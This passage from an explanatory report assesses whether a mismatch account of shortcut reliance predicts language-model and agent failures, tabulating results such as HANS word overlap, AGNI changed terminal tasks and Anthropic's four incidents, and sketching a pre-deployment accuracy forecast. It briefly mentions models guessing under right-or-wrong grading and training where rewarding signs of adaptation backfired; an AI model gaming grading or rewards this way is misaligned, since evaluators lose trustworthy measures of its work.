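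The table scores this result and the main findings from earlier sections, taking each paper's account of what came first at its word.

| Finding | Strategy and cue named before the test? | Direction | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probable answers to ciphers (*Embers of Autoregression*) | Yes | Predicted, with typical wrong answers | Not predicted |
| Word overlap on HANS | Yes | Predicted | Roughly implied by the rule |
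| Guessing under right-or-wrong grading | Yes, but after the behaviour was known | Explained afterwards | Not predicted |
| Memorising and generalising in small networks | Yes | Predicted | Predicted for the choice of strategy |
| New combinations and numbers of reasoning steps | Only loosely, as a learned template | Predicted | Not predicted |
| Renamed actions in simulated environments | Yes | Predicted, with exceptions | Not predicted |
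| Changed terminal tasks (AGNI) | Yes, from GPT-5.5's runs | Partly built in | Not predicted |
| Ignored answers (solution injection) | No | Explained afterwards | Not predicted |
| Anthropic's four incidents | No | Explained afterwards, then tested in replays | Not predicted |

HANS provides the closest thing to a prediction of how large a language model's failure would be. A model that accepted every sentence with overlapping words would score 100 per cent where that rule is right and zero where it is wrong, and the four models came close to both figures. The prediction worked because the models relied almost entirely on the shortcut. GPT-4's preference for probable answers, by contrast, was only one of several influences, and the theory didn't specify how strong it would be.

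The results on agents are weaker evidence that mismatch predicts failures. AGNI keeps only changes that break the original solution, so GPT-5.5 was almost certain to score lower. The drop for the other six models is closer to a real prediction, because the assumptions came from another model's runs. The size of the average drop is uninformative, though, because Singh and colleagues chose the final tasks partly by how far a weaker model's score had fallen. The training results are also mixed. Practice on changed tasks helped most with changes from the same system, which fits the mismatch account, but the account gave no reason to expect that rewarding signs of adaptation would backfire.

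In principle, researchers could forecast the size of a working model's failures. In the invented example about answer length, test pairs put the original model's accuracy at 55 + 40v per cent, where v is the share of cases in which the longer answer is right. If a sample of real tasks showed that v was 0.6 in deployment, the forecast would be 79 per cent. Researchers could record this forecast before deployment, along with one from a straight line fitted to other models' scores, and later check which was closer to the actual accuracy. The formula assumes that the accuracies measured on the test pairs carry over to the new setting, so a large error would suggest that the model had switched strategies or that the real tasks differed in some other way.

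None of the agent studies in the table included such a forecast. An agent relies on many assumptions in a single task, and a forecaster would need to know how often each one fails in real use. Developers could estimate those rates from records of ordinary tasks if they also examined the tasks in which nothing went wrong.
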